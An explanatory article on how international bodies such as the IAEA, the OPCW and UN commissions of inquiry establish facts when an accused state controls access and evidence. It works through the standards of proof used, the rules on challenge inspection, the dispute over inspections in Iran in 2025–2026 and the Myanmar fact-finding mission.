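# International fact-finding when the accused party controls the evidence

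## What the investigating bodies do and what counts as verified

International fact-finding is the work of establishing, on behalf of more than one state, whether a government or an armed group has broken an international rule. The rule may forbid weapons, as the nuclear and chemical treaties do, or protect people, as human rights law and the laws of war do. The work differs from an ordinary police inquiry because the accused party usually governs the place where the evidence is. It decides who can cross the border, which buildings investigators can enter and which officials they can interview.

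How much belief a published finding deserves depends on which body made it, what that body had to establish, how sure it had to be, and how much of the evidence it managed to see.

### The bodies and their powers

An inspectorate is a permanent organisation with treaty rights to check whether states keep their commitments. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that nuclear material is not used for weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague does the equivalent for chemical arms. States agree to these powers in advance. A country that joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, this gives the agency both the right and the obligation to apply safeguards to all nuclear material in all the state's peaceful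 nuclear activities. The state submits a declaration, an official list of its relevant materials, sites and activities, which inspectors then check. They make routine visits to agreed points in declared facilities and may ask for a "special inspection" elsewhere if the state's information is inadequate. Many states have also accepted an additional protocol, which entitles inspectors to more information and access to more locations.

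Inspectors cannot force their way into a site. When North Korea denied access to two sites in 1993, the IAEA's governing board found that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had gone to weapons. It reported the country to the UN Security Council, leaving the Council to decide what to do next.

*Commissions of Inquiry and Fact-Finding Missions* (2015), the standard reference from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), defines these commissions as temporary, non-judicial bodies that investigate alleged violations of human rights law, the laws of war or international criminal law, and recommend what to do. Any of the UN's main political organs, including the Security Council and the Human Rights Council, can set one up, as can the Secretary-General or the High Commissioner for Human Rights. OHCHR supported or fielded close to 50 between 1992 and 2015.

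A commission's terms of reference usually include free movement, access to all places and documents, and protection for anyone who talks to the investigators, but the commission generally has to ask for these things. The Human Rights Council "urged" North Korea to admit its 2013 commission but could not compel it to. Speakers at a 2011 conference, summarised in the Geneva Academy's *The UN Human Rights Council*, observed that commissions with a Security Council mandate under Chapter VII of the UN Charter (the chapter on binding measures) got access and cooperation more often than those of the Human Rights Council. The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, is among the weaker bodies. It can examine a state only with that state's consent, and it publishes only if all the parties to the conflict agree. *Report on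 Digitally Derived Evidence Used in UN Human Rights Fact-Finding Missions* (Ali, de La Bourdonnaye and colleagues, 2020) found no public reports by the commission.

The Secretary-General's Mechanism falls somewhere between an inspectorate and a commission. The General Assembly created it in 1987 for allegations of chemical or biological weapons use, and the Security Council reaffirmed it a year later. Any member state can report an allegation, and the Secretary-General may then send a team, according to the UN disarmament office (UNODA) page *Secretary-General’s Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*. The decision does not need Security Council approval, so no permanent member can veto it, but the team needs the host state's permission to enter. For biological weapons, whose treaty has no inspectorate, this is the only international mechanism for investigating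 alleged use, as the Frankfurt peace research institute PRIF (2026) points out. It has no inspectors of its own and draws on experts and laboratories that states have nominated. The roster had 649 qualified experts in July 2026, according to UNODA's *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026).

Courts have the most formal authority. International criminal courts, created by treaty or by Security Council resolution, try individuals and can issue warrants and orders. The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. It can call on a party to produce a document, and it formally notes any refusal. Neither kind of court has a police force. *Defining the Purposes, Mandates and Outcomes of Fact-Finding Commissions* (Aksenova and Bergsmo, 2015) notes that international prosecutors may fail to obtain necessary evidence because national authorities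 do not cooperate, and cites the International Criminal Court as an example. Courts also tend to become involved late. Fact-finding missions on the former Yugoslavia, Rwanda, Cambodia and Lebanon all came before the tribunals for those places and helped bring them about.

### What the accused party controls

The most obvious thing an accused government controls is access to its territory. It can keep investigators out, or let them in and insist that its own security forces accompany them. An escort also affects witnesses. OHCHR wants interviews held in private because people may hold back in front of others or suffer for what they say, and it tells commissions to take this into account when they weigh testimony they could not take privately. Officials can also frighten witnesses long before investigators arrive.

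Records are kept in ministries, barracks and hospitals, where the accused party can withhold them. They may also burn in a war, so investigators cannot tell whether missing records were concealed or lost by chance.

Investigators also rely on physical samples, such as soil, blood, dust from a factory wall or fragments of a munition. Whoever controls the site decides who collects them and when. A sample's value as evidence also depends on its chain of custody, the unbroken record of who held it from collection to analysis. A laboratory can show that a vial contains a nerve agent, but the custody record is needed to show that the contents came from the crater and not from somebody's stockpile. Human rights commissions mostly avoid this problem. OHCHR advises them to photograph, film and draw physical evidence, and to take an object away only in very exceptional cases, such as when it might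 otherwise disappear, with full documentation of its handling, transport and storage.

Time is the least visible of these and perhaps the most useful to a government with something to hide. OHCHR warns investigators that a mismatch between a witness's description and the site may only mean that someone has since put up a building or cut down trees, but a guilty party can also make such changes deliberately. Commissions also work to deadlines, so a government that spends four months of a six-month mandate discussing visas has used up most of the inquiry without refusing anything.

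### Four questions that need different evidence

Commissions mostly investigate whether an event happened and who did it, while inspectorates mostly check whether a declaration is correct and complete. In public argument, people tend to confuse these four questions and treat an answer to one as an answer to another.

Suppose a former prisoner reports torture, and the investigator judges him reliable and records seeing scars that fit his account. OHCHR accepts this observation as corroboration, and the commission may well conclude that the torture took place.

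The scars do not identify the unit that ran the prison or the officer who gave the orders. To identify them, investigators need evidence of who was where and who commanded whom. OHCHR gives an example in which the perpetrators supplied this evidence themselves. An armed group's Facebook page showed a captured government soldier, with his name and the date and place of capture. It then showed him being beaten and, a few days later, showed his body with a warning to others. Once investigators have authenticated such posts, they can use them to connect a particular group to a particular death, which they could not do from a medical examination.

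Some mandates do not include identifying perpetrators. Aksenova and Bergsmo note that the 2009 UN mission on Gaza did not try to identify individual perpetrators, while the earlier commission on the former Yugoslavia collected information on them. In Syria, different bodies handled different questions, and the OPCW (2024) still separately lists its Fact-Finding Mission, the joint OPCW–UN body that looked for perpetrators, and the file on Syria's declaration.

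Correctness means that what the state declared is true. Suppose a state declares 40 kilograms of enriched uranium in a particular storage building. Inspectors go there, count and weigh the containers, measure the contents and compare the results with the records. Everything they need is in the building the state named.

Completeness means that the state declared everything it should have. Inspectors could measure the same 40 kilograms every week for years and learn nothing about a second store across the valley. This is roughly what happened in Iraq. For two decades the IAEA had concentrated in practice on declared material at declared facilities, and in 1991 it discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme. Many people had taken the agency's checks of correctness as an assurance about completeness, though the agency had not misread its measurements.

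Evidence about whether a declaration is complete has to come from outside the declaration, and it can come very late. In 1992 the IAEA's board took up the case of a small amount of plutonium that Romania had reprocessed in 1985 without declaring it. The agency had learned of it from the government that replaced the old regime. In 2022 UN officials told the Security Council that Syria's chemical weapons declaration could not be considered "accurate and complete", according to Global Issues' *‘Gaps, inconsistencies and discrepancies’ continue over Syria’s chemical weapons stance* (2022).

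### How sure a body has to be

A standard of proof is the degree of certainty a body must reach before it states something as a finding. From the lowest to the highest, the ones in use are these:

| Standard | What the evidence must support | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Reliable material, consistent with other verified circumstances, tends to show that a person took part or an event occurred | Darfur (2004) and Timor-Leste (2006), for identifying suspects |
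| Reasonable grounds to believe | A reasonable and ordinarily prudent person would have reason to believe that it happened | Syria (from 2011), North Korea (2013) |
| Balance of probabilities | It is more likely than not | Gaza flotilla (2010), Libya (2011) |
| Clear and convincing evidence | It is much more likely than not, with no agreed figure | What the 2011 conference wanted before a commission publicly names an individual |
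| Beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable alternative explanation remains | Criminal courts |

"Reasonable grounds to believe" has become the usual standard of proof for UN human rights missions. Ali and colleagues found it in every report they examined, all from 2015 to 2020. Read literally, it allows a commission to make a finding without deciding that the event was more likely than not to have happened. The rules on corroboration are stricter. OHCHR tells investigators to aim for two further independent and reliable sources for each piece of information, though one may be enough when the original source is reliable and first-hand. In the missions Ali and colleagues studied, no amount of second-hand material, such as reports from campaign groups or descriptions of a general pattern, could support a finding on its own.

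The labels for standards of proof are less precise than they look in the table. OHCHR lists the flotilla mission under balance of probabilities, but the mission's members reported that they had to feel sure of their conclusions, which sounds much closer to the standard in a criminal court. A commission's own description of its test is a safer guide than the test's name.

OHCHR says that the choice of standard of proof may depend on the information a commission can get, and participants at the 2011 conference heard that a shorter timetable may force a lower standard. Both adjustments are sensible, but the accused party strongly influences how much information and time a commission gets. It can therefore obstruct the inquiry and later complain that the findings rest on a weak standard. Even if that complaint is accurate, it is not evidence that the event did not happen.

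An acquittal does not refute a commission's finding. A commission may correctly find reasonable grounds to believe that soldiers shot civilians in a village, and a court may also correctly acquit the one officer on trial because doubt remains about his part in the shooting.

### Finding nothing, being unable to conclude, and there being nothing

Inspectorates usually report in a different form. The strongest statement the IAEA makes about a country is the "broader conclusion" that all the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities. The agency can draw this conclusion only for states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol. Its staff do so after evaluating all the information available to them, if they have found no indication that declared material has been diverted from peaceful use, that declared facilities have been used for undeclared production,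 or that there are undeclared nuclear material or activities anywhere in the state.

The conclusion that a country has committed no violation rests on inspectors having looked and found nothing of concern. How strongly their search supports that conclusion depends on how likely it was to find a violation if there was one. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a state has a hidden plant, and that inspectors never raise a false alarm. If they would find a real plant nine times in ten, then finding nothing lowers the chance to about 2 per cent. If they would find it only one time in ten, the chance is still about 18 per cent, so the inspection has barely changed the estimate. The announcement could read the same in both cases. The IAEA accepts that absolute assurance is not possible and describes what it offers as credible assurance.

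When an investigating body says "we cannot conclude", it is describing the limits of its own knowledge, though people often mistake this for a polite accusation. For 2024, the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 of the 137 states that had both agreements in force. For another 61, it could conclude only that declared material remained in peaceful use, because it was still evaluating whether anything undeclared existed. It had reached a conclusion on the correctness of those states' declarations but not yet on their completeness, which does not imply that it suspected them.

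Sometimes the agency can conclude even less, for reasons that have little to do with guilt. Some states with very little nuclear material still operate under an old protocol that exempts them from inspections, and the IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about them because its rights to check are too limited. Ukraine did not receive the broader conclusion for 2025 because conditions outside its control kept inspectors from verifying some declared material, according to EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the European Union's response to the agency's annual report. The agency found no sign of proliferation concern there. It also reached no conclusion about material at several Iranian facilities, and the EU attributed the failure to verify Iran's highly enriched uranium to Iran's persistent lack of cooperation.

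## Getting access, and how it is refused

International investigators almost always enter a country with its government's consent. The legal routes differ mainly in when the government consents and what can happen if it withdraws that consent.

### The legal routes to a site

A commission of inquiry usually has to request access after the alleged violation, when the government has most reason to refuse. The UN can set up a commission against a state's wishes, but the investigators still need visas from that state. In late 2017 Alice Debarre, writing in The Global Observatory, named Syria, Eritrea, North Korea and Burundi as countries that had never let such investigators in. Governments tend to give reasons that sound legitimate. Myanmar argued that a mission would stir up hostility between its communities, and others have said that they are already investigating or that UN investigators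 are biased.

By contrast, a state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention agrees in advance to routine, short-notice OPCW inspections of the chemical plants it declares. Notice can be as short as 24 hours for plants handling the most dangerous group of chemicals. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention (2024) counted 383 inspections in India by June 2024. On these routine visits, inspectors go only to sites the state has declared.

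The IAEA's additional protocol goes further by giving inspectors "complementary access". They can visit any building on a nuclear site, and various other locations, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already on the site. They can use these visits to look for undeclared material or to clear up an inconsistency in the state's paperwork.

Without the protocol, the agency can still ask for a special inspection, even of a place the state never declared, but the state has to agree. If it refuses, the agency's board can declare the access urgent and essential, and can then report the state to the Security Council. The board did both in 1993 after North Korea refused an inspection, and the agency has not tried to impose one on an unwilling state since.

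The Security Council can order a state to admit inspectors whether or not it agrees, as it did with Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Any of the five permanent members can veto such an order. Members may also disagree about whether an existing order is still in force. Britain, France, Germany and the United States hold that in September 2025 the Council restored six older resolutions requiring Iran to suspend uranium enrichment under IAEA checks. In the debate recorded in the UN Security Council's *Non-proliferation*, China replied that the Council had finished with the Iranian nuclear issue on 18 October 2025, and Russia tried to prevent the meeting.

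### Challenge inspection

On paper, the strongest right of access in any of these treaties is the challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article. One member can request a short-notice inspection of another at any site it chooses, declared or not, and the inspected member has no right to refuse.

The accusing state sends its request to the OPCW's Director-General and Executive Council, with the location and the grounds for its concern. An annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention then sets a timetable:

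| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The Executive Council may stop the inspection if three-quarters of its members find the request frivolous, abusive or outside the convention | 12 hours after it receives the request |
| The Director-General tells the host which site the team will inspect | At least 12 hours before the team reaches the country |
| The host starts recording the vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after the team arrives in the country |
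| The host brings the team to the site | 36 hours after arrival |
| The host lets the team inside the perimeter | 108 hours after arrival |
| The team inspects | Up to 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more |

The voting rule favours the accuser, because its opponents need a very large majority to block action and have half a day to assemble one. In most international bodies, the state seeking action would itself need a majority.

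The later deadlines favour the host. A host that gets 12 hours' notice and uses the full 108 hours after the team lands can keep inspectors out for five days after learning which site they want to see. For up to the first 24 of those hours, it does not have to record what leaves the site. Five days is long enough to remove documents or a few canisters, but it helps much less if the state has to dismantle a production line and clean traces of nerve agent from the walls.

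Once inside, the inspectors work under managed access, a set of rules that let them check the site while the host protects unrelated secrets. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also insist that instruments show only whether banned chemicals or their breakdown products are present. If it withholds full access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance another way. At a missile factory, for example, the host can put a sheet over the guidance units, and the inspectors can still wipe the benches and test the wipes for nerve agent. Managed access suits chemical inspections because a sample can often settle the question without revealing anything else about the site.

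Managed access can also reduce the chance of finding anything. The host may ask inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings at random. If illegal work occupies two buildings out of 20, inspectors who choose five have a 45 per cent chance of entering at least one of the two. If they choose ten, the chance is 76 per cent. Finding nothing in five buildings is therefore weak evidence that the whole site is free of illegal work, even if the host has followed every rule.

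No state has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997, even though members have accused one another of breaking it. The United States has made such accusations, and Cuba has accused the United States of violations at its Guantanamo Bay base.

Specialists offer several explanations for why governments have not requested an inspection. To make a convincing request, the accuser may have to reveal intelligence and risk losing its source. If the inspectors find nothing, a guilty state can claim that they have cleared it, and the accuser looks foolish. The accused may retaliate with a request of its own. Diplomats also tend to treat a request as a hostile act and a last resort, and the convention urges members to try consultation first. Governments seldom give their reasons publicly, so these explanations are largely inference. Some officials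 and analysts worry that the right to request an inspection will lose its deterrent effect if nobody uses it. Nobody has seen how the timetable works against a host determined to obstruct it.

### How access fails

Open refusal is the easiest failure of access to recognise. Investigators lose the site, the samples and the local records all at once, but they know what they have lost and can tell their readers. They then turn to refugee testimony, satellite images and other outside evidence. Debarre thought such evidence would always be second best, and noted that critics can object that the investigators never visited the site.

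Delay damages some kinds of evidence more than others. Uranium particles can stay in dust for years, but sarin evaporates quickly, and its traces in a victim's blood fade over weeks. Witnesses talk to each other, which makes their accounts more alike regardless of what they saw. OPCW inspectors reached Douma, in Syria, two weeks after the alleged chemical attack there in 2018. When a team arrives late, finding nothing is weaker evidence that no violation occurred, and anything it does find could have been planted or altered in the meantime.

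Some governments agree to inspections in principle and then attach conditions, such as a political concession or a fixed list of sites. The evidence ages while the two sides negotiate. A fixed list also lets the accused party choose the sample, so clean results at the listed sites are very weak evidence about the sites it left out.

Escorts and restricted interviews mainly affect testimony. If a security officer sits beside a worker who says that his factory makes fertiliser, the worker would probably say the same whether or not it was true, so his answer is weak evidence. An admission made in front of the same officer is much stronger evidence. Before the 2003 war, Iraqi scientists often asked for an official or a tape recorder in the room, and inspectors could not be sure whether the scientists or the government wanted this.

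A government can also clear the site before it lets anyone in, by taking away equipment, demolishing buildings or scraping off the topsoil. This usually destroys the evidence of scale and purpose first, while small traces survive. In 2019 the IAEA took samples at a warehouse in Turquzabad, a district of Tehran, after shipping containers had been removed. It found particles of processed uranium, which indicated that nuclear material or contaminated equipment had been there, but not how much or where it went. Satellite or aerial images may show the clearing, which gives investigators a date to ask about.

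### Iran since June 2025

Iran has refused access, delayed it and set conditions on it, and war has made it harder to say how much of the lost access is Iran's choice. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. Before the attacks, IAEA inspectors had been visiting Iranian facilities almost every day, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان* (2026). The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.

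The agency's knowledge had gaps before the war. Iran stopped applying the additional protocol in February 2021, and inspectors have had no complementary access since. They also lost access to the workshops that make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, so they no longer know how many Iran has.

They knew much more about the uranium itself. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 per cent, and the remaining step is short. The agency had verified 432.9 kilograms and relied on Iran's information and past operating records for the rest, though people often describe the whole amount as verified. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, has said the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build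 them, but that this does not mean Iran has one.

Inspectors should normally check such material every month, according to WSOC-TV's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. Seals, cameras and frequent visits give the agency continuity of knowledge, the unbroken monitoring that lets it rely on earlier measurements. It has lost this for the declared uranium at the bombed facilities. If inspectors return, they will have to find and measure the material again, and the bombing will make any shortfall hard to explain. If they find 400 kilograms, the missing 40, almost enough for a bomb by Grossi's estimate, might be under rubble, might have escaped from a broken container, or might have been driven away.

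#### The plant at Isfahan

Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day, and they have never seen the plant. In a November 2026 report, quoted in CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA wrote that it did not know the plant's "exact location" or whether it held nuclear material.

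Diplomats believe that the plant is inside a tunnel complex at Isfahan. Before the war the same complex held uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent, and Grossi said in March 2026 that the agency thought a significant amount of the most highly enriched material was there. The agency has therefore had to consider that Iran may have both the uranium and a place to enrich it further in the same tunnels. In February 2026 it told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance, but the agency could not determine from the images what the vehicles were carrying.

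Iran replied that both the plant and the tunnels had come under illegal military attack. The agency then offered to begin by examining the plant's design information in Tehran, without going to Isfahan, but it was still waiting for that information in November.

#### Which sites inspectors have visited

The IAEA's own reports show that its inspectors have visited Iran more than once since the first war, contrary to some press accounts. Before the second war began in February 2026, Iran had admitted them at least once to every facility that escaped the 2025 bombing, except a power plant in the early stages of construction. Inspectors were at the Bushehr nuclear power station on 1–3 June 2026, and Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian version of the agency's November report, records further work there in September and October. JNS's *Iran says IAEA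 can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*, for example, reports just one visit since the first war, to inspect Bushehr in September 2026.

Since that second war began, they have visited only one facility, Bushehr, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel. An inspection there can confirm that the fuel is in place but provides no information about the 60 per cent uranium. The number of visits is therefore a poor measure of the agency's access.

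Reports also differ on whether anyone struck nuclear sites again in 2026, partly because many mention only the 2025 attacks. The IAEA recorded that US and Israeli attacks from 28 February 2026 hit the sites of some nuclear facilities. In satellite images it saw damage to the entrance buildings of the enrichment plant at Natanz, severe damage to a heavy water plant at Khondab and a damaged structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor. The agency does not class the heavy water plant as a nuclear facility, which may account for some of the disagreement. Iran Daily's *US, Israel to blame for war crimes* gives Iran's count of 17 waves of strikes on its safeguarded sites in 2025 and 2026. The agency's June report confirms damage at particular places but does not support or refute that total.

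#### The referral and the November report

The IAEA's board had found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, the day before the bombing, because Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities at several undeclared locations. The agency's statute required the board to report the finding to the Security Council, but the board held back to give Iran more time, according to the UK government (2026).

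The IAEA's Board of Governors referred Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026, Iran's first referral in 20 years. The vote was 23 in favour and three against (China, Russia and Niger), with eight abstentions (bne IntelliNews, 2026). A referral does not itself give inspectors access, because the Council would still have to agree on what to do, and China and Russia can veto its decisions.

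The agency circulated its next report on 13 November. According to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, the agency wrote that Iran's lack of cooperation left it "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion of declared nuclear material" to non-peaceful uses. It had warned Iran in January that this would happen if Iran did not provide the reports and the access.

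That wording covers only the material Iran declared. The agency had written in June that it could give no credible assurance about undeclared material until Iran applied the additional protocol. In the same report it listed what it "cannot verify", including the size of the uranium stockpile, the number of centrifuges and whether enrichment has stopped. None of this is a finding that Iran has diverted uranium to a weapon, as Tabnak, an Iranian news site, correctly noted when it published the text.

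#### Iran's reasons and the Western reply

In September, Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, said that Iran had not suspended its obligations but was unable to carry them out while military operations and threats continued (Najafi 2026, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*). He relied on two rules of treaty law, one for obligations that events have made impossible and one for a fundamental change of circumstances. He also pointed out that the agency had withdrawn its own inspectors for safety, and blamed the attackers for the loss of continuity of knowledge.

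Iranian officials also suspect that inspections would help their enemies. Khaleej Times' *Iran says will not allow UN inspections of damaged nuclear sites* (2026) quotes the deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, saying that the request to see the damaged sites was "likely aimed at assessing the effectiveness of American weaponry". An inspector's account of which tunnels had survived would be useful to anyone planning another strike. The agency's confidential reports also leak quickly. Reuters had seen the November report by the day it came out. Earlier that month, the US military had offered a $20 million reward for information on Iran's nuclear programme.

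France, Germany, Britain and the United States answered Najafi at the same September meeting. In their statement, published by the UK government as *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), they accepted that safety concerns had affected inspections but said that, according to the agency, no technical or nuclear safety reason now kept inspectors out. They also said that nothing allowed Iran to suspend its safeguards agreement. In November they accused Iran of "stonewalling", Murphy reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

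This reply does not answer part of Iran's case. A site can pose no radiation danger and still be a likely target for the next air raid, and one of the four governments behind the reply had carried out the raids. The four also did not address the risk that information from an inspection might guide new strikes.

Even so, Iran's reasons do not explain everything it has withheld. Its safeguards agreement requires a written report on the damaged facilities and the material in them, which Iran could send without letting anyone into a bombed tunnel. Because the report would tell the agency where the uranium is, the fear of new strikes gives Iran some reason to withhold it, but there is very little support for the claim that compliance is impossible. Iran has also kept inspectors out of the Tehran Research Reactor, which the 2025 attacks did not damage. But it admitted them to Bushehr, where it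 had little to lose, in June 2026, five weeks after it had reported an attack on that site, so war had evidently not made inspections impossible everywhere.

Najafi also objected that the agency has never reported the diversion of even "one gram" of material. That is correct, but the board's finding was about cooperation. If only proven diversion counted as a breach, a state could avoid being found in breach by keeping out the inspectors who could prove it.

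Iran's conditions have also changed. In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. Iran ended it in November after the board passed a critical resolution. Iran had taken no steps to carry it out by then, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. In June 2026 Iran and the United States signed a memorandum that left the fate of the enriched uranium to a final agreement, with dilution under IAEA supervision as one option. Grossi said the memorandum required access for inspectors, while Tehran insisted that the key sites would stay closed until the final agreement, as The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran* reported. President Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July.

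By mid-November Gharibabadi was saying that inspectors could not see the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, added that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Grossi had told the board on the first day of the bombing in 2025 that nuclear facilities must never be attacked. He could repeat this more strongly, but he has no power to end the war.

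## Gathering evidence from outside the accused's territory

Most UN human rights inquiries now have to work at least partly from abroad. PIAC, an Australian public-interest law organisation that has investigated abuses in Sri Lanka from a distance, reports that in recent years over two-thirds of the commissions and missions supported by the UN human rights office have been refused access or faced serious restrictions on it. Those inquiries depend on evidence that gets out of the territory and on what cameras and sensors can record from outside it.

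### What investigators can collect

Refugees are usually the first source, because they may reach a neighbouring country within days and can speak there without an official in the room. They can describe what soldiers did, wore and said. Investigators test an account by asking for details that someone who was not there would get wrong, and by comparing it with the accounts of people who fled separately. Defectors, officials or soldiers who changed sides, are rarer, but they may know who gave the orders. They may also want asylum, money or revenge, and they have no direct knowledge of what happened after they left.

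Everyone in a refugee camp had a reason to leave and managed to do so, which makes refugees a biased sample of the country. Suppose soldiers attack ten of a district's hundred villages, and people flee only from those ten. Every refugee will truthfully describe an attack, and an investigator who has only their interviews may conclude that soldiers attacked the whole district. The bias can also make a death toll based on survivors' accounts too low, because nobody can interview a family that died together.

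Camps also change testimony. In his foreword to Bergsmo and Stahn's *Quality Control in Fact-Finding* (2020), Mads Andenæs, a law professor and former UN investigator, cites reports that Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh were worn out by repeated interviews, and that intermediaries influenced which refugees the investigators met. In the same book, the barrister Geoffrey Robertson advises investigators to reach refugees before camp leaders teach them an approved version of events. He accepts that a coached story may be true but would still discount it, because it is meant to serve a purpose such as a faction's politics or an asylum claim.

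Satellite images can show that a village was standing on one date and had burned down by a later one. Investigators can buy them from the satellite operator, so neither side in the dispute has had a chance to alter them. Ali and colleagues found that UN missions mostly treat such images as primary evidence and have used them to locate military installations in Sri Lanka and to assess damage in the Palestinian territories. But an image of a burnt house does not show who set it on fire, and cloud can hide a place for weeks.

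A video posted online may show a face or a unit badge, details that satellite images cannot capture. To authenticate a video, investigators look for the earliest copy, match hills and buildings to satellite images to find the location, and check whether the shadows and weather fit the claimed date. A common deception is to put a new caption on an old clip. Tests for tampering will not catch this, because the footage itself is genuine. Even a correctly labeled clip may leave out relevant events, because the person filming chose when to start and stop.

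Refugees can also carry physical samples across a border, such as a leaf or a shell fragment, but these usually arrive without a custody record. Blood taken from the injured at a hospital in a neighboring country is somewhat better evidence because investigators can watch a doctor draw it. They still rely on the patient to say where the exposure happened.

Foreign governments can supply intercepted calls, drone footage and reports from informants. They choose what to hand over and often conceal how they got it. In February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile germ-weapon laboratories. His main source was an Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence had interviewed and the Americans had barely met. Council members had no way to question him. Searches after the invasion found no such laboratories, and in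 2011 the engineer admitted that he had invented them.

Remote sensors can gather evidence without willing witnesses. The organisation preparing for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, has about 300 stations worldwide that record ground vibrations and sound in the sea and air, and sample the air for radioactive material. Seismic stations can locate an underground explosion, estimate its size and usually distinguish it from an earthquake. To show that the explosion was nuclear rather than conventional, the network must detect radioactive material that has leaked out. A station in Canada detected radioactive xenon about two weeks after North Korea's 2006 test. No station detected any after the 2009 test, and detection took 55 days after the 2013 test. North Korea had announced all three tests, but a state that denied testing could use the absence of xenon to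 dispute that an explosion was nuclear. Few other violations can be detected from another continent, and no such network would detect a torture cell or a small store of nerve agent.

### The Myanmar mission

According to *Navigating between principle and pragmatism* (Harwood, 2018), Myanmar opposed the fact-finding mission that the Human Rights Council created in March 2017, and barred its members from the country. The mission wrote three times to ask for entry, sent a list of questions and offered the government its draft findings to correct, but received no official reply (detailed findings, UN Human Rights Council, 2018).

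It focused mainly on Rakhine State in western Myanmar. On 25 August 2017 an armed Rohingya group, ARSA, attacked a military base and up to 30 security posts there, killing 12 people. The army responded with what it called "clearance operations", and by August 2018 nearly 725,000 Rohingya, members of a mostly Muslim minority, had fled to Bangladesh.

The mission held 875 in-depth interviews with victims and eyewitnesses. Its staff visited different parts of the camps unannounced, gave priority to new arrivals and, where they could, chose people who had not yet spoken to any other organisation or journalist. They also made sure that no single group or individual supplied their witnesses. These precautions protect well against coaching but less well against the bias that comes from interviewing mainly people who left, though the mission also spoke to Buddhists and Hindus from Rakhine, members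 of armed groups and some former officials. It could not interview any serving official or soldier.

For each incident in its report, the mission required one credible first-hand source and independent corroboration from at least one other source. The second source could be another eyewitness, a satellite image, someone who had heard the story directly from a person they knew, or a summary in a human rights group's report. This rule can fail if both sources rely on the same person's account. The mission reduced that risk by trying to question the researchers behind second-hand reports and by checking some organisations' raw notes.

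The mission made an exception for torture and sexual violence, which often have no second witness. It accepted a single credible first-hand account if the account fitted what the mission already knew about the incident, or about similar incidents in the area, and matched what the interviewer could see, such as scars or signs of trauma. The exception is reasonable, but it makes some individual findings depend on the general pattern. If the mission had been wrong about that pattern, it would have accepted more accounts that fitted its mistaken view.

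#### What the images added

UNOSAT, the UN's satellite analysis programme, helped the mission count the burned villages and buildings. The main report, the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission on Myanmar* (2018), states that at least 392 villages, 40 per cent of all settlements in northern Rakhine, were partly or totally destroyed, along with at least 37,700 buildings. Interviews alone could not have produced the 40 per cent figure, because refugees could not report on every settlement that was still standing.

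The mission also used the images to check the government's account. They showed burned Rohingya areas next to untouched Rakhine Buddhist settlements, a pattern that would be very unusual for accidental fires or damage from fighting. Much of the burning happened after 5 September, when the government said the operations had ended. The mission relied on witnesses from many villages to establish who lit the fires. They described soldiers arriving in the early hours, often with other security forces and local Rakhine men. The government blamed ARSA for burning Rohingya villages, but the mission found no indication of this.

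The mission was more cautious about the killing of up to 100 Hindus at Kha Maung Seik. Its first-hand sources confirmed that the killing took place but not who was responsible, and the report left that question open. This is some evidence that the mission did not accept everything refugees told it.

The finding that the army had planned the operations rests on less direct evidence. With no orders or minutes of meetings to cite, the mission inferred planning from a build-up of troops in early August, the similarity of the attacks across a wide area, and public statements, including a Facebook post in which the army's commander called the "Bengali problem" an "unfinished job". The death toll is also uncertain. The mission described Médecins Sans Frontières' estimate of up to 10,000 deaths as conservative, but nobody had counted the bodies. It recommended that an international tribunal investigate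 and prosecute senior generals for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes.

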